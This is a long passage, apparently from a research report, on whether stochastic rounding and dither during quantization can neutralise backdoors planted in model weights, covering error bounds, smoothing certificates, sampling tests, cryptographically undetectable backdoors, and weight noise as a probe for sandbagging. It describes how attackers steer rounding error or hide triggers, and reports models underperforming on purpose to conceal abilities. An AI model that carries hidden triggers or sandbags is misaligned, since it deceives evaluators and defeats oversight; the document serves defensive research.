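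The proof extends Schuchman's condition, under which the characteristic function φ of the dither is zero at every nonzero multiple of 2π/Δ. To fix the first n moments, the first n − 1 derivatives of φ must also be zero at those points. The sum of n independent uniform noises meets this requirement. Its characteristic function is that of a single noise raised to the nth power, so each zero is repeated n times and the first n − 1 derivatives are zero there.

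Making each additional moment of the error independent of the input requires more noise. For n such moments, where n is at least 2, the total variance is (n + 1)Δ²/12. This grows without limit as n increases, and no finite n makes the error fully independent of the input.

Triangular dither, the case n = 2, is the sum of two uniform noises, and its density is a triangle running from −Δ to Δ. The rounding error then has mean zero and variance Δ²/4, whatever the weight's value. A weight on the grid, which stochastic rounding would leave unchanged, stays put with probability 3/4 and moves one step up or down with probability 1/8 each. A weight halfway between allowed values moves half a step up or down with equal probability.

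Wannamaker also proves that no other zero-mean dither fixes both moments with so little noise. A weight halfway between two allowed values is at least Δ/2 from every allowed value, so its squared error is at least Δ²/4. If the variance is the same for all weights, it must therefore be at least Δ²/4. Triangular dither gives every weight this minimum variance, which stochastic rounding gives only to the halfway weights.

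The attacker can still influence the shape of the error. The error's third moment, which measures how lopsided it is, still depends on p, though its largest magnitude is half that under stochastic rounding. This matters most when a behaviour depends on a few weights, because the sum of many independent errors depends mainly on their means and variances.

Triangular dither also needs a spare allowed value at each end of the range. Without one, a block's largest weight can move inwards but not outwards, which gives it an average error of Δ/8.

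Audio engineers had a good reason to control only the first two moments of the error. In informal listening tests by Lipshitz and colleagues, uniform dither removed the distortion but left a hiss whose level rose and fell with the music. With triangular dither, listeners could not tell the error from steady noise. The researchers saw little point in controlling higher moments that nobody could hear. This reason does not apply to security, because a network built by an attacker might respond to differences that human ears miss.

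### When the random numbers fall short

These results assume a fresh, exact random number for every weight, but real hardware uses a limited number of random bits. According to El Arar and colleagues, the simplest method in a draft IEEE standard uses r random bits and rounds 2ʳp down to a whole number before comparing it with the random number. This makes the chance of rounding up slightly too small, so on average the weight comes out too low by up to Δ/2ʳ. With 16 bits, this error is less than 1/60,000 of a step. With 2 bits, a weight 24% of the way up a step never rounds up.

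*On Stochastic Rounding with Few Random Bits* (2025) requires only that the errors average to zero across all the values between two neighbouring representable numbers. This is sensible for ordinary data, but an attacker can put every weight where the bias is greatest. The deployer therefore needs the mean error to be zero or negligible for each value separately.

Some manufacturers have proposed stochastic rounding without a random number generator. El Arar and colleagues report that Huawei's design takes its random bits from the least significant digits of the number being rounded, and that NVIDIA and Mellanox have similar ideas. This may work well for training, but when the deployer quantizes an attacker's weights, the attacker has chosen those digits. The rounding is then deterministic, so none of the theorems apply.

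Zhan and colleagues take another shortcut, sharing one random draw across each block to save time when compressing the running averages that training software keeps. The errors within a block can then line up again. If stochastic rounding used a single draw for the tampered toy block, all seven free weights would round up together with probability 0.6, and the block would signal in 60% of draws, up from 16%.

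### What an attacker can still steer

The table compares the four methods on an evenly spaced grid, with no clipping and a separate secret draw for each weight. In every row, the attacker can still influence Δ through the block's largest weight.

| Method | Mean error | Variance | Largest error | What the attacker can steer at a given Δ | Tampered toy block signals | Two equal weights come to differ by more than 0.01 |
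|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest rounding | −Δ/2 to Δ/2, depending on the weight | 0 | Δ/2 | The exact error of every weight | Always | Never |
| Stochastic rounding | 0 | 0 to Δ²/4, depending on the weight | Just under Δ | How much noise each weight gets, and its shape | 16% | 0% to 50%, depending on position |
| Triangular dither | 0 | Δ²/4 | Just under 1.5Δ | Only the shape of the noise, from the third moment up | 18% | 41% to 50%, depending on position |
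| Subtractive dither | 0 | Δ²/12 | Δ/2 | Nothing | 17% | 81% |

The three random methods give almost the same result for the tampered block, but their results differ when the attacker rearranges it. For the block with six free weights on the grid, the chance falls from 16% to zero under stochastic rounding and from 18% to 17% under triangular dither. It does not change under subtractive dither.

The last column shows the opposite pattern. Subtractive dither gives the attacker nothing to control, but it most often triggers behaviour that depends on comparing two equal weights. Methods that keep weights on the grid leave the two weights exactly equal in at least half of all draws. The method with the strongest theorem therefore doesn't always trigger noise-conditioned behaviour least often.

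## How random rounding errors add up in a network's output

The theorems so far concern the error in a single weight, but a user sees only the output of all the weights together. Much of the network's computation consists of weighted sums like the toy block's total. Random errors largely cancel in a sum of many terms, so the attacker loses most of the influence that nearest rounding provides. But other parts of a network respond to the size of an error as well as its direction, and there the effects of random errors can accumulate.

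### One weighted sum

If a unit has inputs x₁ to xₙ and rounding adds an error eᵢ to each weight, the unit's output shifts by e₁x₁ + … + eₙxₙ. Under nearest rounding, no error is larger than Δ/2. An attacker who gives every error the same sign as its input can therefore shift the output by up to

(Δ/2)‖x‖₁,

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the inputs' absolute values.

Under stochastic rounding, each term eᵢxᵢ averages zero and has at most two possible values, which are Δ|xᵢ| apart. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent random quantities with limited ranges, then bounds the chance of a shift of at least t in either direction:

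P(|shift| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / (Δ²‖x‖₂²)).

Here ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared inputs. The same bound holds for subtractive dither, because each of its errors also has a range of one step. Under triangular dither the range can be two steps, which doubles the bound on the shift at a given probability.

With 4,096 inputs of size 1 and a step of 0.001, ‖x‖₁ is 4,096 and ‖x‖₂ is 64. Aligned errors shift the output by 2.05, but under stochastic rounding the shift stays below about 0.10 with at least 99% probability. The table repeats the calculation with the same step and other numbers of inputs.

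| Inputs of size 1 | Shift from aligned errors | Stochastic rounding, 99% bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 1.2 |
| 256 | 0.128 | 0.026 | 4.9 |
| 4,096 | 2.05 | 0.10 | 20 |
| 65,536 | 32.8 | 0.42 | 79 |

The aligned shift grows in proportion to n, while the random one grows in proportion to √n. Stochastic rounding could in principle do more damage than nearest rounding because a single error can approach a full step, and Croci and colleagues point out that this makes its worst-case bounds twice as large. In the example with 4,096 inputs, however, the chance of a shift of 2.05 or more is less than 1 in 10⁸⁸⁹.

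Random rounding achieves this without making the individual errors smaller. If all 4,096 weights lie halfway between allowed values, nearest and stochastic rounding both move every weight by 0.0005, and only the pattern of signs differs. The pattern of small weight changes can greatly affect a network's output. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) limited how far any single weight could move, much as rounding does, and still found small changes that installed backdoors in image and language models. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) derives exact formulas for the smallest weight change that flips a simple network's answer on a given input. In a single weighted sum, the most efficient change is proportional to the inputs, and a random pattern of thousands of errors is very unlikely to resemble it.

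The gain is largest when a sum has many inputs of similar size. The tampered toy block has only seven free weights, and for it Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the unwanted signal appears in at most 83% of draws, while the true figure is 16%. If one input is far larger than the rest, ‖x‖₁ and ‖x‖₂ are almost equal and the bound is no better than in the aligned case. The attacker wrote the layers that produce these inputs, so the deployer cannot assume they are similar in size.

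Both limits are also proportional to Δ, which the attacker can increase by planting large weights. Seo and colleagues tested an attack of this type that succeeded 68.2% of the time after ordinary quantization and 58.7% of the time when the defender added Gaussian noise.

### The same rule in numerical analysis

Numerical analysts have long used the rule of thumb that if the worst possible error in a calculation with many rounded steps grows in proportion to n, a realistic estimate grows in proportion to √n. Connolly, Higham and Mary (2021), in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis*, proved that this rule holds under stochastic rounding for many calculations in linear algebra. For a weighted sum of n terms, the worst-case bound under nearest rounding is about nu, where u is the largest relative error that nearest rounding can make in one operation. Under stochastic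 rounding, the relative error factor on each term stays below about 2λ√n u with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²/2), where λ is a number the user chooses.

Connolly and colleagues round the result of every operation, which is harder to analyse than rounding a list of stored weights. When a computer adds three numbers, the first rounding changes the total that the second one rounds, so the two errors are not independent. They show that independence isn't necessary, because the next error still averages zero whatever the earlier errors were. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, an extension of Hoeffding's inequality, requires only this and a limit on the size of each error. This matters for methods such as GPTQ, which adjust later weights in response to earlier errors.

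One of their experiments resembles the attack, although nobody tampered with the numbers. They multiplied two long lists of numbers entry by entry and added the products, with every entry in a list equal to the same constant. Nearest rounding made the same error over long stretches of the sum, so the total error grew in proportion to n, while under stochastic rounding it stayed within the √n bound. But when they drew the entries at random between −1 and 1, nearest rounding was slightly more accurate. Stochastic rounding thus protects against unusual numbers but does not necessarily improve results on ordinary ones. Croci and colleagues remark that it is easy to construct examples in which nearest rounding almost reaches its worst case, and an attacker can construct such an example by tampering with a model.

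Other bounds use the variance of the error, which for stochastic rounding depends on where each weight lies within its step. *Stochastic rounding variance and probabilistic bounds* (2022) does this with Chebyshev's inequality and gets better bounds in several situations. In the example with 4,096 inputs, if every weight lay 1% of a step above an allowed value, Chebyshev's inequality would give a 99% bound of 0.06, compared with 0.10 from Hoeffding's inequality. But Chebyshev's bound is much worse for very small failure probabilities, which a deployer who wants a security guarantee would normally care about. With every weight halfway between allowed values and a permitted failure rate of one in a million, it is 32, which is more than any possible shift, while Hoeffding's is 0.17.

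These results also assume that each error averages exactly zero. El Arar, Fasi and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding*, analyse the bias that remains when rounding uses a limited number of random bits. If the bias has the same sign in every term, it grows with n rather than √n. With the simple hardware method described earlier, four random bits could shift the example's output by almost 0.26 if all the inputs had the same sign, which is more than twice the 99% bound on the random part of the error. With 16 bits, the bias would be below 0.0001.

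### Which inputs the bound covers

Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the input doesn't depend on the rounding errors. Connolly and colleagues likewise treat their data as fixed in advance. Someone who has both the full-precision and the compressed weights can subtract one from the other to get every error, then look for an input whose signs match those of the errors. If all the weights started halfway between allowed values, an ideal match would shift the output by 2.05 again.

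An attacker who fixes a secret trigger before the deployer draws the random numbers has no such advantage. The inequality applies to that trigger as to any other input, even though the deployer doesn't know what it is. Testing on sample prompts can't guarantee this coverage, because the sample may not include the trigger.

Covering every possible input at once is harder. The usual method, called a union bound, adds up the chances of failure for all the inputs. If a model reads text in units called tokens, with 50,000 to choose from, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens. If each prompt produces inputs of the same size as in the example, the shift stays below 0.48 for all of them with 99% probability. Covering this many prompts raises the bound only modestly because the chance of a shift falls quickly as its size increases. For prompts of 200 tokens, however, the bound exceeds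 2.1, which is no better than the guarantee for nearest rounding. There are so many long prompts that the union bound cannot rule out one that happens to match the rounding errors.

This calculation covers one output of one layer. Rounding in earlier layers changes this layer's inputs, but its random numbers are independent of those used earlier, so the inequality still applies once the inputs are known. It limits the new error each layer adds but does not account for how later layers change that error.

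### Bounds for practical quantization methods

*Provable Post-Training Quantization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to GPTQ, also called OPTQ. GPTQ makes its adjustments to keep a unit's outputs on a set of sample inputs close to the originals. The paper bounds the combined error over all the samples when GPTQ uses nearest rounding. A small combined error can still include a large error on one sample, and the paper gives examples in which a single output's error grows in proportion to √N, where N is the number of weights feeding the unit.

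With stochastic rounding, they prove a bound on each individual output that grows only with √(log N), provided the inputs keep the same scale. They say the unfavourable examples partly motivate using stochastic rounding for "robustness to adversarial data and weight configurations". By "adversarial" they mean worst cases in the mathematical sense, but a malicious model is one way such a case could arise.

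Bounds on individual outputs are useful because a language model chooses its next token by comparing scores. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single large error can change which token ranks first. If every score moves by less than half the gap between neighbouring scores, the order stays the same. But an attacker can supply a model in which two important scores are almost equal, so even a small error could reverse them.

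The theorem covers only the sample inputs. For m inputs, its failure probability for one unit is at most √2·m/Nᵖ, so the guarantee weakens as the sample grows. The user chooses p, and a larger p lowers this probability limit but loosens the error bound. The paper also considers inputs outside the sample, where the error depends partly on how well the sample represents the data the model will receive. The sample is unlikely to represent a secret trigger. Plain stochastic rounding is less accurate than GPTQ on ordinary data, but it uses no sample, so its guarantee is the same for a trigger as for any other input fixed beforehand.

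### From one layer to many

An error in one layer changes the inputs to the next. Zhang and Saab (2023), in *SPFQ*, proved the first error bounds for quantizing an entire multilayer network, using stochastic rounding. In one version of their method, the algorithm first adjusts a layer's weights to make up for the changes in its inputs, and then rounds the adjusted weights one at a time. With high probability, the errors satisfy

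errorᵢ ≤ c × (sizeᵢ₋₁ + errorᵢ₋₁), where c = Δ√(2πpm log N).

Here errorᵢ is the largest error of any unit in layer i, measured before the activation function and combined over m sample inputs. The term sizeᵢ₋₁ measures the previous layer's original outputs in the same way, and N is the number of units in that previous layer.

For layers of 4,096 units and 1,000 sample inputs, setting p = 3 keeps the failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per layer and makes c about 396Δ. With a step Δ of 0.001, c is about 0.4, so the influence of earlier errors fades from layer to layer. With a step of 0.01, c is about 4, so the bound on an early error grows about fourfold at each layer and by a factor of about 10¹⁹ over 32 layers.

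The errors may grow less than this enormous bound allows. Zhang and Saab report only a minor loss of accuracy when they quantize several image classifiers. But their theorem must hold even for the least favourable weights, and a deployer who receives a model from a stranger has to allow for such weights too.

The theorem also leaves out much of what a language model does. It covers networks in which each layer computes weighted sums and then applies a fixed function to each one, provided that the function cannot magnify differences without limit. It does not cover attention, which relates words to one another, because attention multiplies computed quantities together. The main theorem also assumes that the grid of allowed values never ends. Zhang and Saab have a version for a limited number of allowed values, but it assumes that the weights are drawn at random from a bell curve, and an attacker's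 weights are not.

Without the adjustment step, each layer passes on the errors it receives and adds its own. A layer can magnify an incoming error by as much as its weights allow. If each of 32 layers doubled it, a shift of 0.10 would grow to more than 400 million. A general guarantee that the compressed model stays close to the original therefore needs a limit on magnification, which random rounding doesn't provide.

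### What remains when the average error is zero

Even without magnification, a zero average error in the weights does not imply a zero average change in the output. Let f(W) be an output that varies smoothly with the weights W, and let E be the list of rounding errors. For small errors,

f(W + E) ≈ f(W) + Σ gᵢEᵢ + ½ Σ Σ HᵢⱼEᵢEⱼ.

The slope gᵢ is the rate at which the output changes with weight i. The curvature Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which that slope changes with weight j. The slope terms average zero because every error does. The curvature terms for two different weights also average zero if the errors are independent. Only the terms with i = j survive, because the square of an error is never negative:

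average change ≈ ½ Σ Hᵢᵢ Var(Eᵢ).

The output changes on average by about half the sum of curvature times error variance.

*LOTION* (Kwun, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for stochastic rounding and applies it to the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The formula is exact when the loss is quadratic and approximate for a real network. The paper uses it to train models that tolerate rounding well. In a regression problem with 12,000 weights, this method reached a loss of 0.140 at 4 bits, compared with 0.206 for rounding the exact solution. Because the curvature was fixed in that problem, the improvement came from moving the weights to where rounding did less harm. An attacker also decides where the weights lie, but not in the user's interest.

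For real networks, they replace the full curvature with an approximation that is never negative. This makes sense for training, but an output that matters for security can curve either way. The formula also fails at sharp corners, such as a threshold, where random errors can still change the average, as they do in the tampered toy block.

The sum can be large because a model has so many weights. With a billion weights and a step of 0.001, each variance can be as large as 0.00000025 under stochastic rounding. The average change in the output is then 125 times the average curvature. If the average curvature were 0.01, the output would shift by 1.25 under stochastic rounding and by 0.42 under subtractive dither. Positive and negative curvatures can cancel, and ordinary training may keep the total small, but the theorems about rounding do not require either.

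In the simple integer format, using 8 bits instead of 4 makes the step about 18 times smaller, which reduces the 99% bound on a weighted sum by the same factor. The curvature term scales with the square of the step, so it falls by a factor of about 330.

### A function that is zero until the noise arrives

The function (w₁ − w₂)² is a smooth counterpart of the earlier unit that compares two equal weights. If both weights are 0.3Δ, the function is zero at full precision. It is still zero after nearest rounding, which sends both weights to zero. Under stochastic rounding with independent draws, each weight rounds up to Δ with probability 0.3 and down to zero with probability 0.7. The rounded weights differ with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, in which case the function equals Δ².

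The average value of the function is therefore 0.42Δ². The curvature formula gives the same answer. The curvature for each weight is 2 and each variance is 0.21Δ², so half the sum is ½ × (2 × 0.21Δ² + 2 × 0.21Δ²) = 0.42Δ². Each weight still averages 0.3Δ, and the difference between them still averages zero. The rounding errors average zero, as stochastic rounding guarantees, but the function's average value still differs from its value before rounding.

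| Rounding method | Chance that the weights differ | Average of (w₁ − w₂)² | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Stochastic, one shared draw | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Stochastic, separate draws | 42% | 0.42Δ² | Δ² |
| Triangular dither, separate draws | 46% | 0.50Δ² | 4Δ² |
| Subtractive dither, separate draws | 100% | 0.17Δ² | Just under Δ² |

In the second row, sharing one random draw between both weights would keep the function at zero, because they would always round the same way. But sharing a draw also allows errors to align, and it raised the tampered toy block's chance of signalling from 16% to 60%. Independent draws make errors cancel in a weighted sum, but they also let two equal weights round differently.

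Random rounding removes aligned error, and can itself act as a condition. This function is a minimal example of noise-conditioned behaviour.

Numerical analysts have described similar effects in ordinary software. Connolly and colleagues warn that rounding the same number twice can give different results, so a program that computes xy − yx may not get zero. Croci and colleagues give the example of a quadratic equation with two nearly equal solutions. Software tests for real solutions by checking the sign of b² − 4ac. Stochastic rounding can make this quantity negative when its true value is positive, so the program wrongly reports that there are no real solutions.

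Squares also produce a systematic error. *Bounds on non-linear errors for variance computation with stochastic rounding* (El Arar, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) shows that stochastic rounding biases two standard methods of computing the variance of a list of numbers. To a first approximation, the two biases are equal in size but opposite in sign, so the direction of the error depends on which formula is used. The total error still stays within a bound proportional to √n. The bias is usually tiny at the precision of ordinary scientific computing, but a 4-bit model rounds in far coarser steps.

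No published work appears to have shown noise-conditioned behaviour in a trained model. The nearest results use deliberately chosen changes to a model's weights. *Dormant Neural Trojans* (2022) describes hidden behaviour that appears only after someone makes a specific change to the weights. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) compared a clean image classifier with two that contained ordinary backdoors, and found that carefully chosen changes brought out the backdoor behaviour even without the trigger in the image. A random draw is very unlikely to reproduce a chosen change spread over thousands of weights, so neither result shows that random rounding would have the same effect.

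*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested random noise on behaviour that was already present without it. The researchers added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to the weights of their tampered image classifiers, and the attack success rate never fell below 98%. An attacker can therefore make a hidden behaviour very resistant to random noise. Making noise switch the behaviour on is a different task, because the model would have to behave well at its exact weights, misbehave under a large share of the random noise draws, and keep its ordinary abilities under the same noise.

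## Whether a certificate or a test can close the gap

The theorems about rounding describe the errors in a model's weights, but not how those errors affect its behaviour. A certificate might close this gap by proving that no change of a given size to the weights can alter a behaviour by much. Such certificates exist, but for a language model they require far more noise than the model can tolerate. A test might close it by running many randomly disturbed copies of the model and counting how often one misbehaves. Testing is practical, and subtractive dither makes its results easier to transfer, but a test finds only behaviour that its inputs bring out.

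### Smoothing over the weights

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee about a network without analysing it. The guarantee is based on the network's average behaviour under random noise, which cannot change abruptly even if the network's own behaviour can. Researchers developed the method to protect image classifiers against small changes to their inputs, but the same mathematics applies when the noise is added to the weights.

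Suppose someone adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. Take two sets of weights, w and w′, and any event, such as the model complying with a certain harmful request. The probability of the event differs between the two noisy models by at most

2Φ(‖w − w′‖ / 2σ) − 1.

Here ‖w − w′‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Adding noise to w and w′ produces two clouds of the same shape, one centred on each. The clouds differ most in how often the noisy weights land nearer to w than to w′. This happens with probability Φ(‖w − w′‖/2σ) in the cloud around w, and one minus that in the cloud around w′. The set of weights that produce a particular behaviour cannot separate the clouds any better, however complicated its shape. The bound therefore holds for a malicious model as well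 as for an honest one.

*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to protect watermarks. A watermark here is a set of odd pictures with meaningless labels. The owner trains a network to give those labels to the pictures, so that a stolen copy can be recognised later. To check for the watermark, the owner adds noise to many copies of the weights and takes the median accuracy on the pictures. The certificate limits how far this median can fall if a thief moves the weights by a given distance.

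On CIFAR10 with σ = 1, the guaranteed accuracy on one type of watermark was 93% if the weights moved by up to 0.8, 51% for up to 1 and 5% for up to 1.2. Embedding the watermark lowered ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0%. Even gentle fine-tuning moved the weights by 2 to 3 in its first pass over the data, well outside the certified range.

A deployer is worse placed than the owner of a watermark, because the owner trains the network to tolerate noise, while the deployer receives finished weights from a stranger. A watermark of this type is also technically an ordinary backdoor, so the certificate guarantees that a planted behaviour will survive.

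One side result resembles noise-conditioned behaviour. After fine-tuning, a watermarked network gave the planted label to only 9.4% of the watermark pictures at its exact weights, but the median for its noisy copies was 100%. The noise may simply have made the copies give that label to every picture, which would also score 100% because all the watermark pictures share one label.

### The noise a language model would need

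In a model with 7 billion weights and a step Δ of 0.001, subtractive dither gives each rounding error a variance of Δ²/12, so the error vector w − w′ has a length of about Δ√(7 × 10⁹ / 12), or 24. To keep the probability of every event within 10 percentage points, ‖w − w′‖/2σ must be at most 0.126. The noise on each weight must then have a standard deviation σ of about 96, or 96,000 steps.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that a language model performs almost identically under random noise up to a certain size, then quickly loses all its abilities as the noise grows further. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random disturbances with σ = 0.01 do not reduce its performance on a safety benchmark. They base their example guarantees on a smaller value, σ = 0.003.

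| Goal | Noise σ needed |
|---|---|
| No event's probability changes by more than 10 points | 96 |
| A model that is safe in 99.9% of noisy copies stays safe in at least 90% | 13 |
| No event's probability changes by more than 10 points, if the rounding errors are random and independent | 0.16 |
| For comparison, noise that Qwen2.5-7B tolerates on the safety benchmark | 0.003 to 0.01 |

The second row uses a sharper bound that Chen and colleagues also give. If an event has probability p under noise around w, its probability under the same noise around w′ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖w − w′‖/σ). This bound helps when the model is already almost always safe, but the noise it requires is still more than a thousand times too large.

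The first two rows allow the weights to move in any direction, including the worst one. The third row uses the fact that dithered errors have no preferred direction. If the weights already carry Gaussian noise, independent dither mainly raises the variance of that noise from σ² to σ² + Δ²/12. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in any event's probability to about (Δ²/12σ²)√(N/8), where N is the number of weights. Randomness reduces the required noise by a factor of about 600, but the requirement is still at least 16 times what Qwen2.5-7B is known to tolerate.

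With σ = 0.01, the first bound would cover a distance of only 0.0025, which is the typical length of the rounding errors in 76 of the 7 billion weights. The deployer could instead use a finer grid, but the step would have to be almost 10,000 times smaller to cover the whole model. If the original grid used 4 bits, the finer one would need about 17 bits per weight to span the same range, more than the 16 bits the model probably started with.

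Networks really are this sensitive to some changes in their weights. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction in which to move the weights, every ability they measured collapsed at the smallest distance they tried. A certificate that covers every direction has to account for this one, so a better proof would not remove the problem.

Even with enough noise, the certificate would compare one noisy model with another, rather than with the exact weights. Smoothing would not, for example, stop noise from raising the earlier function (w₁ − w₂)² above zero. The deployer would still have to find out how the model behaves under noise.

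### Counting failures

Subtractive dither makes this easy to test, because the compressed model is the full-precision model plus uniform errors of known width. The deployer can add noise of that width to the original weights, run the model, and repeat with fresh noise, without quantizing anything. Each noisy copy is a fair sample of what compression could produce. The result holds for any grid with the same steps, wherever the attacker has placed the weights within them. With stochastic rounding, the deployer can also draw samples, but has to round the model again for each one, and the result holds only for that grid.

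Suppose each draw of the noise has a probability q of producing a model that fails the test. The chance that n independent draws all produce models that pass is then (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 3/n or more, this chance is at most about 5%, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is just under e⁻³, or about 0.05. So if all n models pass, the deployer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate q is below 3/n. Showing that q is below 1% takes 300 draws without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes three million.

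Chen and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson method, which generalizes this calculation to cases where some draws fail. Forty-four draws without a failure would be enough for a statement like theirs, which claims with 99% confidence that at least 90% of disturbances cause no failure.

In the tampered toy block, the unwanted signal appears in 17% of draws. A deployer who tried 17 draws would have a 96% chance of seeing it at least once, provided they used the input in which every value is 1.

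The deployer also has to be clear about what counts as one trial, because running 3,000 prompts through a single noisy copy tests only one draw of the noise. If each trial uses fresh noise and a fresh random prompt, 3,000 trials without a failure put the failure rate, averaged over draws and prompts, below 0.1%. Some draws could still fail more often than that, but no more than 1% of them could fail on more than a tenth of the prompts.

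Most deployers will ship one particular draw, and a statement about the distribution of draws doesn't show that this one is good. If at most 1% of draws are bad, for example, the model had at most a 1% chance of being bad when it was drawn, but it may still be bad. A deployer who wants to know whether it is should test it directly. Direct testing works after any kind of rounding, including nearest rounding, and requires no theorem about dither.

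Testing the distribution is more useful when one party tests for others who will each draw their own noise, or when the deployer draws new noise at every restart. Even if the failure rate per draw is small, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of deployers.

### Triggers that no test will find

These bounds apply only to the inputs, or the kinds of input, that the deployer tried. If a behaviour also needs a secret trigger, as in Liu and Yan's attacks on agents, a model could pass three million draws without the trigger appearing.

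Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings no efficient test can find a backdoor's trigger. Their example is a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. Random spot checks can confirm that the classifier is accurate, but they miss bad behaviour on inputs that are rare in the bank's data.

Their first construction uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The supplier adds a component that reads every loan application as a message followed by a signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's decision. The supplier can sell applicants small changes to their applications, such as different final digits in the amount requested, that make the signature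 valid.

Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the tampered classifier differs from the original, even if they have its full code. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption. The construction does not hide the checking component, so an inspector who read the code might notice it.

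A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who examines every weight. The supplier runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An efficient method of telling the tampered network from an honestly trained one would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and never trained, so it does not show that a supplier could do the same with a trained language model.

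A signature check depends on exact arithmetic, so it is unclear whether it would survive random rounding. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that changing any single weight leaves its outputs the same, but rounding changes nearly all the weights at once. They also analyse a defence that adds noise to the inputs. It works only if the noise is larger than the change the attacker makes to an input, so an attacker who knows the noise level can get around it by making a larger change.

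Defenders have a better chance against triggers that an attacker installs by training on labelled examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a training procedure that can teach a model to recognise a trigger can teach the defender's model too. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the procedure and reconstruct the trigger rule.

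Kaneko tested two rules with secret keys, one easy and one cryptographically hard, on language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together for the easy rule, while both stayed at chance for the hard one. But someone deploying a suspicious downloaded model rarely has labelled examples of the trigger. The theorem also does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, which anyone who publishes a full-precision model can do.

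### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to find a backdoor to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n, so that totals wrap round as on a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with new values of u, the most common result is almost certainly correct, even if the program always fails when asked for x + y directly.

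The paper applies the same approach to models whose correct outputs nearly follow a linear rule. The defender queries the model at random points on a line through the input of interest and extrapolates from the outputs. The attacker may have corrupted that input and everything near it, but corrupting a large share of random points would make the model visibly inaccurate, and the defender can easily check accuracy. The basic method can multiply the model's ordinary error by 20 times the number of input features. An improved version reduces this growth if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

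The proofs do not assume that the model is honest, but they do make assumptions about the task. The correct outputs must be close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a member of a class that includes shallow decision trees. The inputs must also follow a suitable distribution, and the attacker must have no influence over the task. The paper shows that no method of this kind can work for every distribution. The method does not currently apply to language models, because nobody knows of a comparable rule for working out the right answer to one prompt from the answers to other, random prompts.

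Goldwasser and colleagues also explain why smoothing over inputs fails against a malicious model. Smoothing relies on the model being right at most points near the input, and an attacker can corrupt all of those points. The same objection applies to smoothing over weights, because an attacker who chooses W also chooses how models with nearby weights behave.

### Noise as a test for concealed abilities

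Random noise can also reveal things that ordinary tests miss. Some researchers add it to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They reason that concealment may be more fragile than the ability behind it, so the right amount of noise could disrupt the concealment but leave the ability intact. Tice and colleagues reported in 2024 that noise in the weights sometimes improved the scores of sandbagging models, while honest models tended to get worse. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reproduced the main effect on school mathematics problems with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only for some random seeds.

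The effect was much weaker in models trained to hide an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to identify them. After the game, the researchers added noise to the weights and divided each model's best score across noise levels by its score without noise. This ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was holding back and 1.038 on tasks where it was not. For models prompted to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2.

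Picking the best of several noisy scores tends to give a ratio above 1 even for an honest model. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the method was unreliable and could not distinguish a model concealing its ability from an honest model that had not shown its full ability. By contrast, training on a single correct demonstration of the task brought out the full performance of every sandbagging model, though it also improved some honest models.

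*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared noise with other methods on larger models. Prompts gave each model a reason to underperform. The table gives the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Score without intervention | Score with weight noise, and spread over five trials | Best score from any other method |
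|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 33.0% ± 2.8 | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 56.5% ± 7.8 | 76.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 45.9% ± 8.2 | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 40.7% ± 19.3 | 76.8% |

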